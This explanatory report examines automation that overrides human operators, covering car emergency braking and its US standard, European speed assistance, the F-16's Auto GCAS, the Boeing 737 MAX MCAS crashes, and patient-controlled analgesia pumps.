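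A false activation does little harm, since it reduces the brake pressure on one wheel for a fraction of a second. On loose gravel or fresh snow, the system can lengthen the stop because it keeps the wheels from locking and piling up material in front of them. The pedal also pulses under the foot, which can startle drivers who don't expect it, and they may ease off when hard braking is needed.

### Crashes avoided

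The largest study of emergency braking in real crashes comes from PARTS, a partnership through which carmakers and NHTSA share data. According to Automotive Dive's *AEB tech has led to fewer rear-end crashes*, the January 2025 study linked manufacturers' records of 98 million vehicles, covering 168 models from 2015 to 2023, with police reports of 21.1 million crashes in 16 states. The analysis included about 2.1 million of those crashes and found that emergency braking reduced rear-end crashes by 49%. The reduction grew from 46% for 2015–2017 models to 52% for 2021–2023 models, according to *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* by MITRE, the nonprofit organisation that runs the partnership.

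This wasn't a randomised trial, and people who choose a car with more safety equipment may drive more carefully. But other estimates are close. NHTSA cites an estimate of 50% from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. F&I Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say* reports that IIHS found a 43% reduction for pickup trucks, using police reports from 25 states between 2017 and 2020. Counting crashes may understate the benefit, since a collision still counts as a crash when braking has cut its speed from 50 km/h to 14.

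The results for pedestrians are weaker. In the PARTS study, systems that detect pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with people outside vehicles, including cyclists and wheelchair users, by only 9%. IIHS had earlier estimated that such systems reduced pedestrian crashes by 25% to 27%. The two studies counted different crashes, which may explain part of the gap. IIHS also found no clear benefit at night on roads without street lights.

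Emergency braking is best at preventing rear-end crashes, which are much less likely to kill than crashes with pedestrians. In 2019, according to NHTSA, rear-end crashes in which a car or light truck struck another vehicle injured 574,000 people and killed 1,798, or one death for about 320 injuries. Frontal impacts by cars and light trucks injured 50,831 pedestrians and killed 4,069, or one death for every 12 or 13 injuries. Unlit roads at night accounted for 9% of those pedestrian injuries but 36% of the deaths. A system that worked only in daylight or under street lamps could prevent many pedestrian injuries but would do nothing about more than a third of the deaths.

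### Braking for no reason

A car can mistake a harmless object for an obstacle. Radar reflects strongly from metal, including a steel plate lying flat over roadworks. In an example Honda gave NHTSA, a car parked at the right-hand kerb on a left-hand bend can appear directly ahead. Shadows, bridges and overhead signs can also cause these errors. Some early systems reduced the errors by ignoring stationary objects, which made them more likely to miss a stopped car.

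A car that brakes needlessly may be hit from behind. In February 2022 NHTSA began investigating about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after 354 complaints of unexpected braking. The complaints concerned cars using driver-assistance features such as adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, so not all of them involved emergency braking. The same month NHTSA began investigating about 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs over 278 complaints that their emergency braking had activated with nothing in the way. In 2024 it widened the Honda investigation to about 3 million vehicles. Honda suggested that some owners had misunderstood the system and its limits.

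These counts amount to about one complaint for every 1,200 Teslas and one for every 6,100 Hondas, but they are a poor measure of how often cars brake needlessly. Most drivers whose cars do this probably never complain to a regulator, and some who do complain may have missed a real hazard that the car detected.

Even when false activations are rare, they can outnumber the crashes prevented. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2019 and had about 2.2 million police-reported rear-end crashes, or one for every 1.5 million miles. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year would take more than a century to cover that distance. If the car braked needlessly once every ten years, it would do so more than ten times for each such crash. Automatic braking could still be worthwhile, because a crash can kill and most false activations just cause a fright, but a driver may experience only the false activations.

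### The American standard

In 2016 twenty carmakers promised to fit emergency braking to nearly all their cars and light trucks. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have kept the promise for vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. The required performance was modest. A car could qualify by slowing by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, so a car that braked from 25 mph and hit the target at 15 mph could still pass.

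In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to make automatic emergency braking compulsory, which led to the standard FMVSS 127. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires warnings and automatic braking to work between 10 and 145 km/h for vehicles ahead and between 10 and 73 km/h for pedestrians. In track tests at some of these speeds, the car must avoid touching the target.

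| Main test | Speed of the tested car | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car, driver doesn't brake | 10–80 km/h | Day |
| Stopped car, driver brakes too weakly | 70–100 km/h | Day |
| Car in front brakes, 12–40 m ahead | 50 or 80 km/h | Day |
| Adult crossing from the right | 10–60 km/h | Day and dark |
| Child walking out from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Adult standing in the road | 10–55 km/h | Day and dark |
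| Adult walking along the road | 10–65 km/h | Day and dark |

The test with the child shows the benefit of a machine that reacts faster than a driver. The mannequin moves at 5 km/h and may emerge only 2.2 metres to the side of the car's centre line, which it reaches about 1.6 seconds later. At 50 km/h the car needs 0.87 seconds of full braking, leaving about 0.7 seconds to recognise the child and build up brake pressure. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond would barely have begun to brake and would hit the child at about 47 km/h.

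Two tests check for false activation, both at 80 km/h in daylight. In one the car approaches a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks, and in the other it drives between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. The car fails if it adds braking of 0.25 g or more, where g is the acceleration of gravity. A car that braked just under that limit for a second would lose nearly 9 km/h and still pass. Two staged situations also can't reveal an error that happens once in thousands of miles, so the tests rule out only crude failures.

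NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year. It put the cost at $354 million a year, mostly for better software and partly for an extra radar in the 5% of vehicles that lacked the necessary hardware.

The standard also prescribes a uniform warning symbol. In 2023, NHTSA tested six cars from different manufacturers, and each used a different symbol. Some drivers had complained to Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, that their car displayed the word "BRAKE" but didn't stop. They thought the word described what the car was doing, but it was an instruction to the driver. NHTSA therefore recommends that manufacturers put an exclamation point after any word they add to the symbol.

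### The carmakers' objections

Manufacturers supported emergency braking in general but objected to requiring cars to avoid all contact at high speed. Honda, Nissan and others argued that cars would have to brake earlier, on less reliable evidence and while the driver could still steer away. Many preferred a rule requiring cars to avoid collisions at lower speeds but only to slow down at higher ones. Mitsubishi pointed out that a 10 km/h bump from behind is about as unlikely to cause a severe injury as no contact at all.

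NHTSA replied that steering works only if the next lane is free and the driver can handle a sudden swerve at speed. It also expected well-designed systems to avoid false activations, for example by working out the shape of the road, and said it would keep monitoring complaints. The arithmetic does support the manufacturers' point that at 80 km/h the car has to act before the last chance to swerve has passed. But a driver looking at a phone won't use that chance, and few drivers practise emergency swerves. The better argument for allowing light contact is that waiting gives the car more evidence. If an extra tenth of a second of observation greatly reduced false activations, an impact at 14 km/h might be acceptable when the target is a car, but it would be much harder to defend when the target is a pedestrian.

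The two sides also disagreed about whether the standard was achievable. None of the 11 vehicles in NHTSA's 2020 research met every requirement. Of six 2023 models, one passed each test involving a vehicle ahead at least once, though it passed the hardest condition in only two of five attempts. NHTSA saw this as proof that the technology existed, and noted that courts allow it to set standards that force manufacturers to improve. But the standard allows no failed runs, and the result did not show that the car could pass reliably. A car with a 40% chance of passing a test has only about a 1% chance of passing it five times in a row.

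### Switching the system off

Carmakers and dealers also wanted to let drivers switch emergency braking off. Many favoured the United Nations regulation that applies in Europe and elsewhere. Under that regulation, drivers must take at least two deliberate actions to turn the system off, and it comes back on whenever the car restarts. They cited false activations and a Consumer Reports survey in which only 59% of respondents were satisfied with their emergency braking.

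NHTSA refused to let manufacturers provide a control just for switching the system off, except in police vehicles, which may need to ram a suspect's car or drive in tight formation. Another setting is allowed to switch the system off as a side effect. A towing mode can do this, for example, because hard braking with an unbraked trailer can make the vehicle jackknife. A warning light must then come on. The system must return to its normal setting at the next start, except in low-range four-wheel drive.

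The ban on the switch still allows carmakers to let drivers override the system during an emergency. The standard doesn't specify what the car should do if the driver steers or accelerates while it is braking, and many systems can be overridden by turning the wheel sharply or pressing hard on the accelerator. An override affects only that one emergency, whereas a switch removes protection in every later one, including those the driver doesn't notice in time.

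NHTSA had been more willing to let some owners switch off their air bags. One good reason for the difference is that an air bag protects the people inside the car, while emergency braking also protects pedestrians and the people in the car ahead, who have no say in its settings. The case for a switch is strongest for a car with a known fault that makes it brake repeatedly for no reason. Without one, the driver may have to choose between not driving and accepting the risk until the manufacturer repairs the car.

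### A deadline in doubt

FMVSS 127 gave most manufacturers until September 1, 2029, to comply. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, a second notice that NHTSA published in November 2024, granted some requests for small changes, mainly to the warnings and the test with the hidden pedestrian. The industry also challenged the standard in a federal appeals court. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by the law firm Nelson Mullins, reports that the case is on hold and that the government told the court in March 2026 it was preparing to extend the deadline by two years.

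NHTSA published the proposal on November 24, 2026. According to its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, large manufacturers would have until September 2031 to comply and small ones until September 2032. Despite the announcement's title, the extension is only a proposal, open for comment for 60 days. As of early December, the 2029 deadline still stands.

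NHTSA has become less optimistic about the technology since 2024, when it wrote that performance had improved dramatically between the 2020 and 2023 models. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, now says that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected", and preliminary tests show that 2025 models still have trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA is also asking for data on false activations and the dangers of unexpected braking, issues it largely left to manufacturers in 2024.

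Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which calls the delay unnecessary. The group finds it especially odd when the government is speeding up the introduction of self-driving cars, which also depend on automatic braking. If the 2024 estimate of 362 lives saved a year is right, a two-year delay could lead to several hundred more deaths. The number would be lower if many models met the standard early, or if cars that passed on a test track did worse on real roads at night. The new test results make worse performance on real roads more likely, and they also show that the manufacturers' doubts were partly justified.

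### Speed assistance in Europe

There is much more time to respond to speeding than to an imminent crash. Since July 2024, all new cars sold in the European Union have had to include intelligent speed assistance, which gets the speed limit from a camera that reads road signs, a digital map, or both. When the car exceeds the limit, the system may sound or vibrate a warning, push the accelerator back against the driver's foot, or gently reduce engine power. It doesn't apply the brakes. The driver can override it by pressing harder on the pedal, or switch it off for the rest of the journey, but it comes back on the next time the car is started.

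A small increase in speed can make a large difference. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond needs 32.9 metres to stop from 50 km/h, and would just avoid a pedestrian at that distance. At 60 km/h, the same driver covers 25 metres before braking begins and hits the pedestrian at 44 km/h.

A speeding driver has minutes to slow down, so the dispute over speed assistance is about freedom. Opponents object that it nags or restrains competent adults and that it makes mistakes, such as reading a sign meant for a slip road or using an old map. Drivers have time to correct these errors easily, which is a good reason to allow an override. But drivers who simply want to speed can use the same override, and the system can't distinguish them from drivers who are correcting an error.

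A limit that drivers could not override would stop both. The argument that drivers should be free to speed is weak, since speeding is already illegal and the people most at risk are often outside the car. A stronger objection is that a false activation would leave the driver stuck at 30 km/h on a motorway with lorries approaching from behind. Virginia passed a law in 2025 that uses firm limits more narrowly, letting courts order speed limiters for some drivers convicted of reckless driving, much as they order ignition locks for drunk drivers. The court has evidence that these drivers misuse their control over speed, whereas the European rule has to suit everyone who buys a car.

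## Aircraft systems that override the pilot

Emergency braking can bring a car to a stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so a system that takes the controls from a pilot must fly the aircraft out of danger and then return control. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does this on American fighters that are about to hit the ground. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX airliner could also move the controls against the pilots' wishes. Its false activations led to two crashes that killed 346 people.

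### Pulling up at the last moment

A fighter pilot can fly a working aircraft into the ground after losing track of which way is up, concentrating on a target for too long, or fainting in a tight turn as blood drains from the brain. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 fatalities, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*.

Auto GCAS stores a map of terrain heights and uses satellite navigation to locate the aircraft on it. It projects the flight path over this terrain and continuously calculates whether a recovery begun at that instant would clear the ground by at least a small margin. The recovery typically consists of rolling the wings level and pulling up at about 5 g. The system does nothing while there is still time to wait. When any more delay would make a crash unavoidable, it carries out the recovery and returns control to the pilot.

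The last safe moment depends on the angle of the dive. Suppose a fighter is diving at 250 metres per second (900 km/h). In a 5 g pull-up, about 1 g only balances gravity, which leaves 4 g to curve the flight path. The path is then roughly part of a circle with radius

r = v² / 4g = 250² / (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,590 metres

and an aircraft diving at an angle θ loses a height of r(1 − cos θ) before it levels out.

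| Dive angle | Height lost in the recovery | Latest start before impact |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 24 m | 0.6 s |
| 30° | 213 m | 1.7 s |
| 60° | 796 m | 3.7 s |

These figures leave out the safety margin and the time needed to roll upright.

A warning has to come earlier than an automatic pull-up, because the pilot needs time to respond. If the designer allows two seconds for that, a warning in the 10° dive must sound 2.6 seconds before impact instead of 0.6. Pilots who fly low through valleys or dive at targets are often that close to the ground on purpose, with a pull-up already planned. To them such a warning is a false alarm, and after enough false alarms they ignore the warnings. An automatic pull-up at the same point would be worse, since it would spoil the attack. A warning also can't help a pilot who has fainted. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight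 test* (Whitcomb and colleagues, 2011) concluded that any further large reduction in crashes would require systems that take control.

Pilots could accept such a system if it waited until they would already have acted. Flynn, a test pilot who worked on the F-16 and F-35 versions, said in Aviation Today (2018) that extensive testing had produced a threshold of 1.5 seconds. A pilot who was conscious and knew where the ground was would have reacted by then. Waiting therefore keeps the system out of the pilot's way, and the lack of a response is evidence that something is wrong. But waiting also means that the recovery has to be violent. *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (Suplisson, 2015) describes extremely agile manoeuvres at the last second, close to the ground, where there is little room to correct an error in the map or the aircraft's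 position.

### Doing nothing when in doubt

The designers ranked the collision avoidance system's three requirements in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. The FAA VAIL project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that, in practice, this order means the system does nothing unless it can confirm both that the danger is real and that its recovery would make things safer.

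If Auto GCAS fails to activate, the pilot is no worse off than in an aircraft without it, but a false activation could injure the pilot, overstress the wings or throw the aircraft out of control, perhaps a few metres from another fighter. Because pilots rarely faint, even a tiny rate of false activation would produce more needless recoveries than saves.

A pilot who disagrees with an automatic recovery can cancel it with a switch on the control stick. The switch barely reduces protection when the system matters most, because an unconscious pilot won't press it. A disoriented pilot might cancel a recovery by mistake, but the designers accepted that risk when they gave the pilot's freedom priority over avoiding a collision.

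The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, but its count is undated, so the total may now be higher. One of the pilots was a student in Arizona who fainted during a mock dogfight that reached 8.4 g. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) describes the declassified film, in which the F-16 falls into a steep dive and recovers by itself. These saves are easier to believe than most estimates of lives saved by safety devices, because Auto GCAS acts only when an alert pilot would already have pulled up. The FAA VAIL project reports that F-16s had no crashes of the kind the system is designed to prevent for more than eight years after it was installed.

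The F-35 began to receive Auto GCAS in 2019. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites an official estimate that the system will prevent more than 26 crashes over the life of a fleet of more than 3,200, or about one for every 120 aircraft. *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems*, from the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, attributes the technology's eventual acceptance to cost savings.

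Flynn expected airliners to have something similar before long, but Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today that they had no such plans. One difficulty is that an airliner can't pull up as sharply as a fighter. Countering gravity takes 1 g, so an aircraft pulling 2 g has only 1 g left to curve its path upward, while one pulling 5 g has 4 g. At the same speed, the aircraft pulling 2 g therefore needs four times the height to recover. The system would have to step in much earlier on an airliner, when the crew might still be about to act.

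### Why Boeing added MCAS

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Certification rules don't allow the control column to become easier to pull as a stall approaches. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, investigated the first crash, and according to its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), Boeing added MCAS to meet this rule. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots wouldn't need simulator training for it.

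MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots raise or lower the nose by pulling or pushing the column, which moves a hinged surface behind the stabiliser. They then "trim" the aircraft by pressing a switch that changes the angle of the whole stabiliser, so they don't have to keep pulling or pushing. MCAS trimmed the nose down when the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and the autopilot was off.

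MCAS was meant to make the control column feel right in a situation that airline passengers should never experience, though news reports often called it an anti-stall system. Pilots could normally react fast enough to prevent a stall without it, because the stick shaker, a motor that rattles the column, warned them in time to lower the nose.

A 737 MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS read only one of them on each flight. Such readings had been wrong before, and KNKT cites Boeing records of 27 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which a 737's stick shaker went off during or shortly after take-off. A false reading caused noise and confusion on older models, but on the MAX it could also make MCAS push the nose down.

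MCAS also removed one of the pilots' usual defences. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stops the electric trim from moving the nose down. MCAS needed to trim down while the pilot was pulling up, so Boeing disabled this cutout whenever MCAS was active. Pilots could still interrupt MCAS with their trim switches, but it would start again five seconds after they let go if the sensor still showed a high angle.

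### A three-second assumption

Boeing first limited MCAS to moving the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after deciding that the aircraft also needed MCAS at low speed, Boeing raised the limit to as much as 2.5 degrees. The limit applied to each activation, so repeated activations could move the stabiliser much further.

Boeing's safety assessment rated an unwanted activation as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", so the engineers didn't have to draw a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause an accident. A fault tree could have shown that one broken sensor was enough to cause one.

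The rating depended on how pilots would respond. Boeing followed guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, in assuming that they would react within three seconds and then trim away any remaining force on the column. Test pilots and engineers discussed repeated activations but considered them no worse than a single one, because they expected the crew to correct each in turn.

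In the second crash, MCAS moved the stabiliser 2.5 units (about 2.5 degrees) in nine seconds. A pilot who stopped it after three seconds would have needed to correct only about 0.8 units. But many drivers taking over from automated cars needed longer than that.

Boeing's simulator tests also made the problem easier to recognise than it would be in flight. Engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but they didn't simulate the sensor fault that would trigger it. On a real flight, that fault would also set off the stick shaker and make the captain's speed and altitude readings differ from the first officer's. The crew would have to find the trim problem among several alarms, most of which pointed to other problems.

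### Lion Air flight 610

On October 28, 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The new sensor read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the stick shaker started at take-off and MCAS began pushing the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the captain that the aircraft was diving. The captain cut power to the electric trim with a pair of switches between the seats, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

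Afterwards the captain reported the conflicting speeds and altitudes, but not the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches. An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed would have pointed the engineers to the fault. Boeing intended every MAX to have this alert, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display that Lion Air hadn't chosen. Engineers in Jakarta worked on other parts and cleared the aircraft to fly.

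The aircraft took off again the next morning with 189 people on board. Less than two minutes later the flaps finished retracting, and the stabiliser moved nose-down for ten seconds. The first nose-up trim came eleven seconds after this movement began, not three. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again, which kept MCAS from operating. Nearly three minutes later the flaps were retracted again, and the cockpit recording contains no discussion of why.

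MCAS then activated 21 times in just over five minutes. The captain countered it each time and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. Meanwhile the first officer was talking to air traffic control and looking for the unreliable airspeed checklist, which he found more than three and a half minutes after the captain first asked for it. The manuals didn't mention MCAS, and neither pilot recognised that the trim was the main problem.

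The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The table shows what happened in the last minute. The stabiliser was at 5.4 units before the first activation in the table, and lower numbers mean the nose is further down.

| Seconds before the recording ended | MCAS trimmed down for | Stabiliser moved to | First officer then trimmed up for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 8 s | 3.4 | 1 s |
| 39 | 3 s | 2.9 | 5 s |
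| 27 | 8 s | 1.3 | 2 s |
| 11 | 4 s | 0.3 | 2 s |

MCAS trimmed the nose down for a total of 23 seconds. The first officer trimmed it up for a total of 10 seconds, while pulling on the column with a force that reached 103 pounds. Everyone on board died when the aircraft hit the sea.

KNKT criticised the crew's coordination and noted that the first officer had struggled with manual flying in training. But the captain had handled MCAS for five minutes without knowing it existed, and a safe design shouldn't let one handover lead to a fatal dive. According to the report, as quoted by Malaysiakini, the design and certification "did not adequately consider the likelihood of loss of control". In the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of accident investigation at the FAA, blamed both Boeing's design and the FAA's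 oversight.

### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA warned airlines that a faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down trim, and told pilots to use the cutout switches. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used them four months later but still lost control. The times below come from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022).

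On March 10, 2019, shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15. The left stick shaker started. The crew engaged the autopilot on the third attempt, but it disconnected after about half a minute, and MCAS activated four seconds later.

| Time after the first MCAS activation | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | MCAS trims down for 9 seconds, moving the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units |
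| 0:14 | Captain trims up for 2 seconds |
| 0:22 | MCAS activates again |
| 0:28 | Captain trims up for 9 seconds, leaving the stabiliser at 2.3 units |
| 0:38 | Crew cuts off the electric trim at about this time |
| 0:43 | MCAS activates a third time, but the stabiliser doesn't move |
| 1:56 | First officer, trying to trim by hand, reports that it isn't working |
| 3:11 | Crew has restored the electric trim and trims up twice, briefly |
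| 3:21 | MCAS trims down for 5 seconds, to 1.0 unit |
| 3:44 | Recording ends |

The cutout switches stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser more than two units below its position when the autopilot was on. For the next two and a half minutes, the pilots pulled on the column with an average force of 94 pounds. Certification tests allow a required pull of at most 75 pounds for a short time with both hands, and 10 pounds for a long time. The engines were still close to take-off power, and the speed rose above the aircraft's limit of 340 knots. Air loads increase with speed and make the stabiliser harder to move with the hand-operated wheel.

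The crew probably turned the electric trim back on because they couldn't hold the nose up any longer. They used it only briefly. Five seconds after they stopped, MCAS activated for the last time, and all 157 people on board died in the crash.

The Ethiopian investigators blamed only Boeing. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), they concluded that repeated MCAS commands had put the aircraft into an "unrecoverable" dive. CAPA's *Ethiopia Ministry of Transport releases report on Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX* adds their findings that Boeing's training on the differences between the MAX and the older 737 was inadequate and that the sensor disagreement message was missing here too.

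American and French investigators, who took part in the inquiry, accepted that the design was at fault but thought the report neglected the crew's role. The NTSB (2023), the US accident investigation agency, said the report paid too little attention to human performance. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* says some of those involved thought the pilots' performance mattered even more than the design.

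The recorded data support some of this criticism. If the crew had reduced power and trimmed the nose further up before using the cutout switches, they would have needed much less force on the controls. But they identified the right switches within 38 seconds, despite the stick shaker, false speeds on the captain's display and a descent warning. Boeing had rated the hazard as if nearly every crew would do this and also trim far enough. Two of the three crews known to have faced the fault died, and the third had an extra pilot in the cockpit.

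### Two sensors and one activation

Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX after the second crash. In its 2019 statement on the Lion Air report, Boeing described three changes to MCAS. It now activates only if both sensors agree, it activates only once in response to a false reading, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. Boeing also revised the manuals and training. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

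With only two sensors, a computer can detect that one is wrong but not which one. The new MCAS therefore stays off when they disagree, just as Auto GCAS does nothing in uncertain cases. The sensors differed by 21 degrees on the Lion Air flight and by as much as 59 on the Ethiopian one, so this change alone would have kept MCAS from activating on either. The other two changes address the rarer case where both sensors are wrong in the same way. They restrict MCAS to one push of limited size, so the pilots can still hold the aircraft level while they work out what happened.

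### Was MCAS too much automation?

Shneiderman uses MCAS as his main example of excessive automation. An alternative view is that the automation was reasonable and that a bad sensor arrangement, secrecy towards pilots and weak certification caused the crashes. Auto GCAS is a useful comparison because it also acts without the pilot's approval.

| | Auto GCAS | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
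| Evidence needed | A predicted collision, based on position, flight path and terrain | A high reading from one sensor | High readings from two sensors |
| If the data are doubtful | Does nothing | Acted anyway | Does nothing |
| False activation | Possible if the map or position is wrong | Possible whenever the one sensor failed, and repeated for as long as it did | Requires two matching failures |
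| Pilots' knowledge | They train with it | None before the first crash | Manuals and training cover it |
| Can the pilot win? | Yes, with a switch | Only by trimming back fully each time, or by cutting off the trim early enough | Yes, by pulling on the column |

If "excessive" means that the machine did too much of the task, the comparison between Auto GCAS and MCAS counts against Shneiderman. Auto GCAS briefly flies the whole aircraft, whereas MCAS moved one control surface. The redesigned MCAS still does the same job without the pilot's approval.

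Secrecy can't be the whole explanation either. Pilots should have been told about a system that could move the stabiliser against them, and knowing about it might well have saved the Lion Air flight. But the crew of the previous flight survived without knowing about it, and the Ethiopian crew died despite having been warned. Weak certification explains why the fault reached passengers, but it doesn't explain what the fault was.

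MCAS's reliance on a single sensor is a better explanation, since comparing that sensor with the other one would have prevented both crashes. But every sensor fails sometimes, and this failure was deadly because MCAS could keep pushing the nose down until the pilots were no longer strong enough to resist. Shneiderman is right in the sense that MCAS had too much power over the pilots, and two of Boeing's three changes to the software reduced that power.

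MCAS should have needed stronger evidence than Auto GCAS before it acted, but Boeing let it act on much less. If Auto GCAS fails to act when the pilot is unconscious, the aircraft hits the ground, so there would have been some excuse for letting it act on weak evidence. If MCAS fails to act when it is needed, the column feels too light near a stall, but the stick shaker still warns the crew. A false activation of MCAS, however, could bring down an airliner.

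## Pain pumps and insulin pumps

The pilots fighting MCAS had seconds to find the fault. A patient in pain after an operation can usually wait several minutes for a drug, and a person with diabetes often has an hour or more to correct rising blood sugar. That is long enough for the patient to take part in the decision. The patient also has information that the machine lacks, such as how much a wound hurts or that dinner is about to start.

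### A button for pain relief

Ordinarily, a hospital patient who needs more pain relief calls a nurse, who fetches and gives a dose of an opioid such as morphine. In patient-controlled analgesia, the patient presses a button and a pump sends a small dose into a vein. Hospitals began using the method in the 1970s, according to *Safety and monitoring of patient-controlled intravenous analgesia*, a study of German hospitals. Motamed (2022), in *Clinical Update on Patient-Controlled Analgesia for Acute Postoperative Pain*, says the method usually removes the gap between feeling pain and getting the drug, and allows for differences in how people respond to opioids.

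Too much opioid slows breathing and can stop it. Because morphine takes several minutes to reach its full effect, a patient who kept pressing the button until the pain went away could take far too much. The pump therefore has a lockout, a period after each dose when it won't give another, and a limit on the total dose over a longer period. Medical staff set both in advance, and the patient can't override them. Shneiderman gives typical lockouts of 6 to 10 minutes and total limits that cover one to four hours.

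Suppose each successful press delivers 1 mg of morphine, the lockout is 8 minutes, and the limit is 20 mg in any four hours. (The dose and the limit are invented, since staff choose them for each patient.) The lockout alone would allow 30 doses in four hours. A patient who pressed at every opportunity would receive the 20th dose after 19 × 8 = 152 minutes. The pump would then deliver nothing until minute 240, when the first dose stops counting toward the limit. The four-hour limit therefore determines how much morphine this patient can receive, and a slightly longer or shorter lockout would change only how soon the patient reaches it.

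| Lockout | Most that the lockout alone allows in four hours | Patient reaches 20 mg after | Wait for the next dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 min | 40 mg | 114 min | 126 min |
| 8 min | 30 mg | 152 min | 88 min |
| 10 min | 24 mg | 190 min | 50 min |

If the four-hour limit were 30 mg and the lockout still 8 minutes, only the lockout would ever delay a dose. Neither restriction delays someone who presses once every 12 minutes, even when the limit is 20 mg.

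The lockout keeps doses from piling up before they take effect, and the total limit prevents a slower build-up. But a patient in severe pain could go 88 minutes without a dose because the settings were too low. That is a missed activation, and a nurse or doctor has to change the settings or the drug to correct it.

Refused presses can alert staff to the problem. *A practical guide to acute pain management in children* suggests dividing the number of presses by the number of doses delivered. The ideal ratio is 1, and a ratio above 2 may mean that the pain is poorly controlled or that the patient has misunderstood what the button is for. Some patients in pain don't press the button, often because they fear an overdose or addiction.

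### When somebody else presses

Nobody can predict exactly how much opioid a particular patient needs, so a dose within the limits may still be too much. The main protection is then the patient's drowsiness. Opioids usually make people sleepy before they slow breathing dangerously, and a sleeping patient doesn't press the button, so the pump stays idle while the drug wears off.

A relative who presses the button removes this protection. *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents* explains that relatives often want to spare the patient pain on waking. In the example above, if the patient fell asleep after 8 mg, a relative could give 12 mg more in about an hour and a half without exceeding either limit.

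Hospitals sometimes let a trained nurse press the button for a patient who can't understand it or doesn't want it. According to the same review, this is less safe than leaving the button to the patient, but nurses know more about pain treatment than relatives do. It also reports that parents of children under five have used the button with high satisfaction. A complete ban on pressing for someone else would also have a drawback, because a young child may have no other way to use the pump.

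The German study also attributes serious incidents to additional sedative drugs, wrongly programmed pumps, and a continuous infusion of opioid on top of the patient's own doses. A continuous infusion bypasses the protection much as a relative pressing the button does, because it keeps running while the patient sleeps. A programming error can also make the pump's limits ineffective. If someone enters the drug's concentration as a fifth of its true value, each press delivers five times the intended dose, and the pump records only a fifth of the total delivered.

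### Four designs for pain relief

Shneiderman's four designs, one for each quarter of his square, differ in who chooses the time and size of each dose.

| Design | Who chooses when | Who chooses how much | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed drip | Staff, in advance | Staff, in advance | Takes no account of changes in pain or drowsiness |
| Machine-chosen doses | Machine | Machine | Sensors can't measure the pain a patient feels |
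| Patient trigger with lockout | Patient, within limits | Staff set the dose per press | Patient must be able and willing to press |
| Patient trigger with adaptive dosing and central monitoring | Patient, within limits | Machine, for each press | Patient can't easily predict what a press will do |

The second design would vary the dose with the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from body sensors. A fast heartbeat may come from pain, fear or fever, so the readings would be an unreliable sign of pain, which the patient could report directly.

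In the fourth design, the patient still asks for each dose, but software sets the amount using sensor readings and facts about the patient and the illness. The patient can find out why the pump limits the drug. Staff in a hospital control centre watch hundreds of pumps, respond to power cuts and other failures, and collect data for improving the next model.

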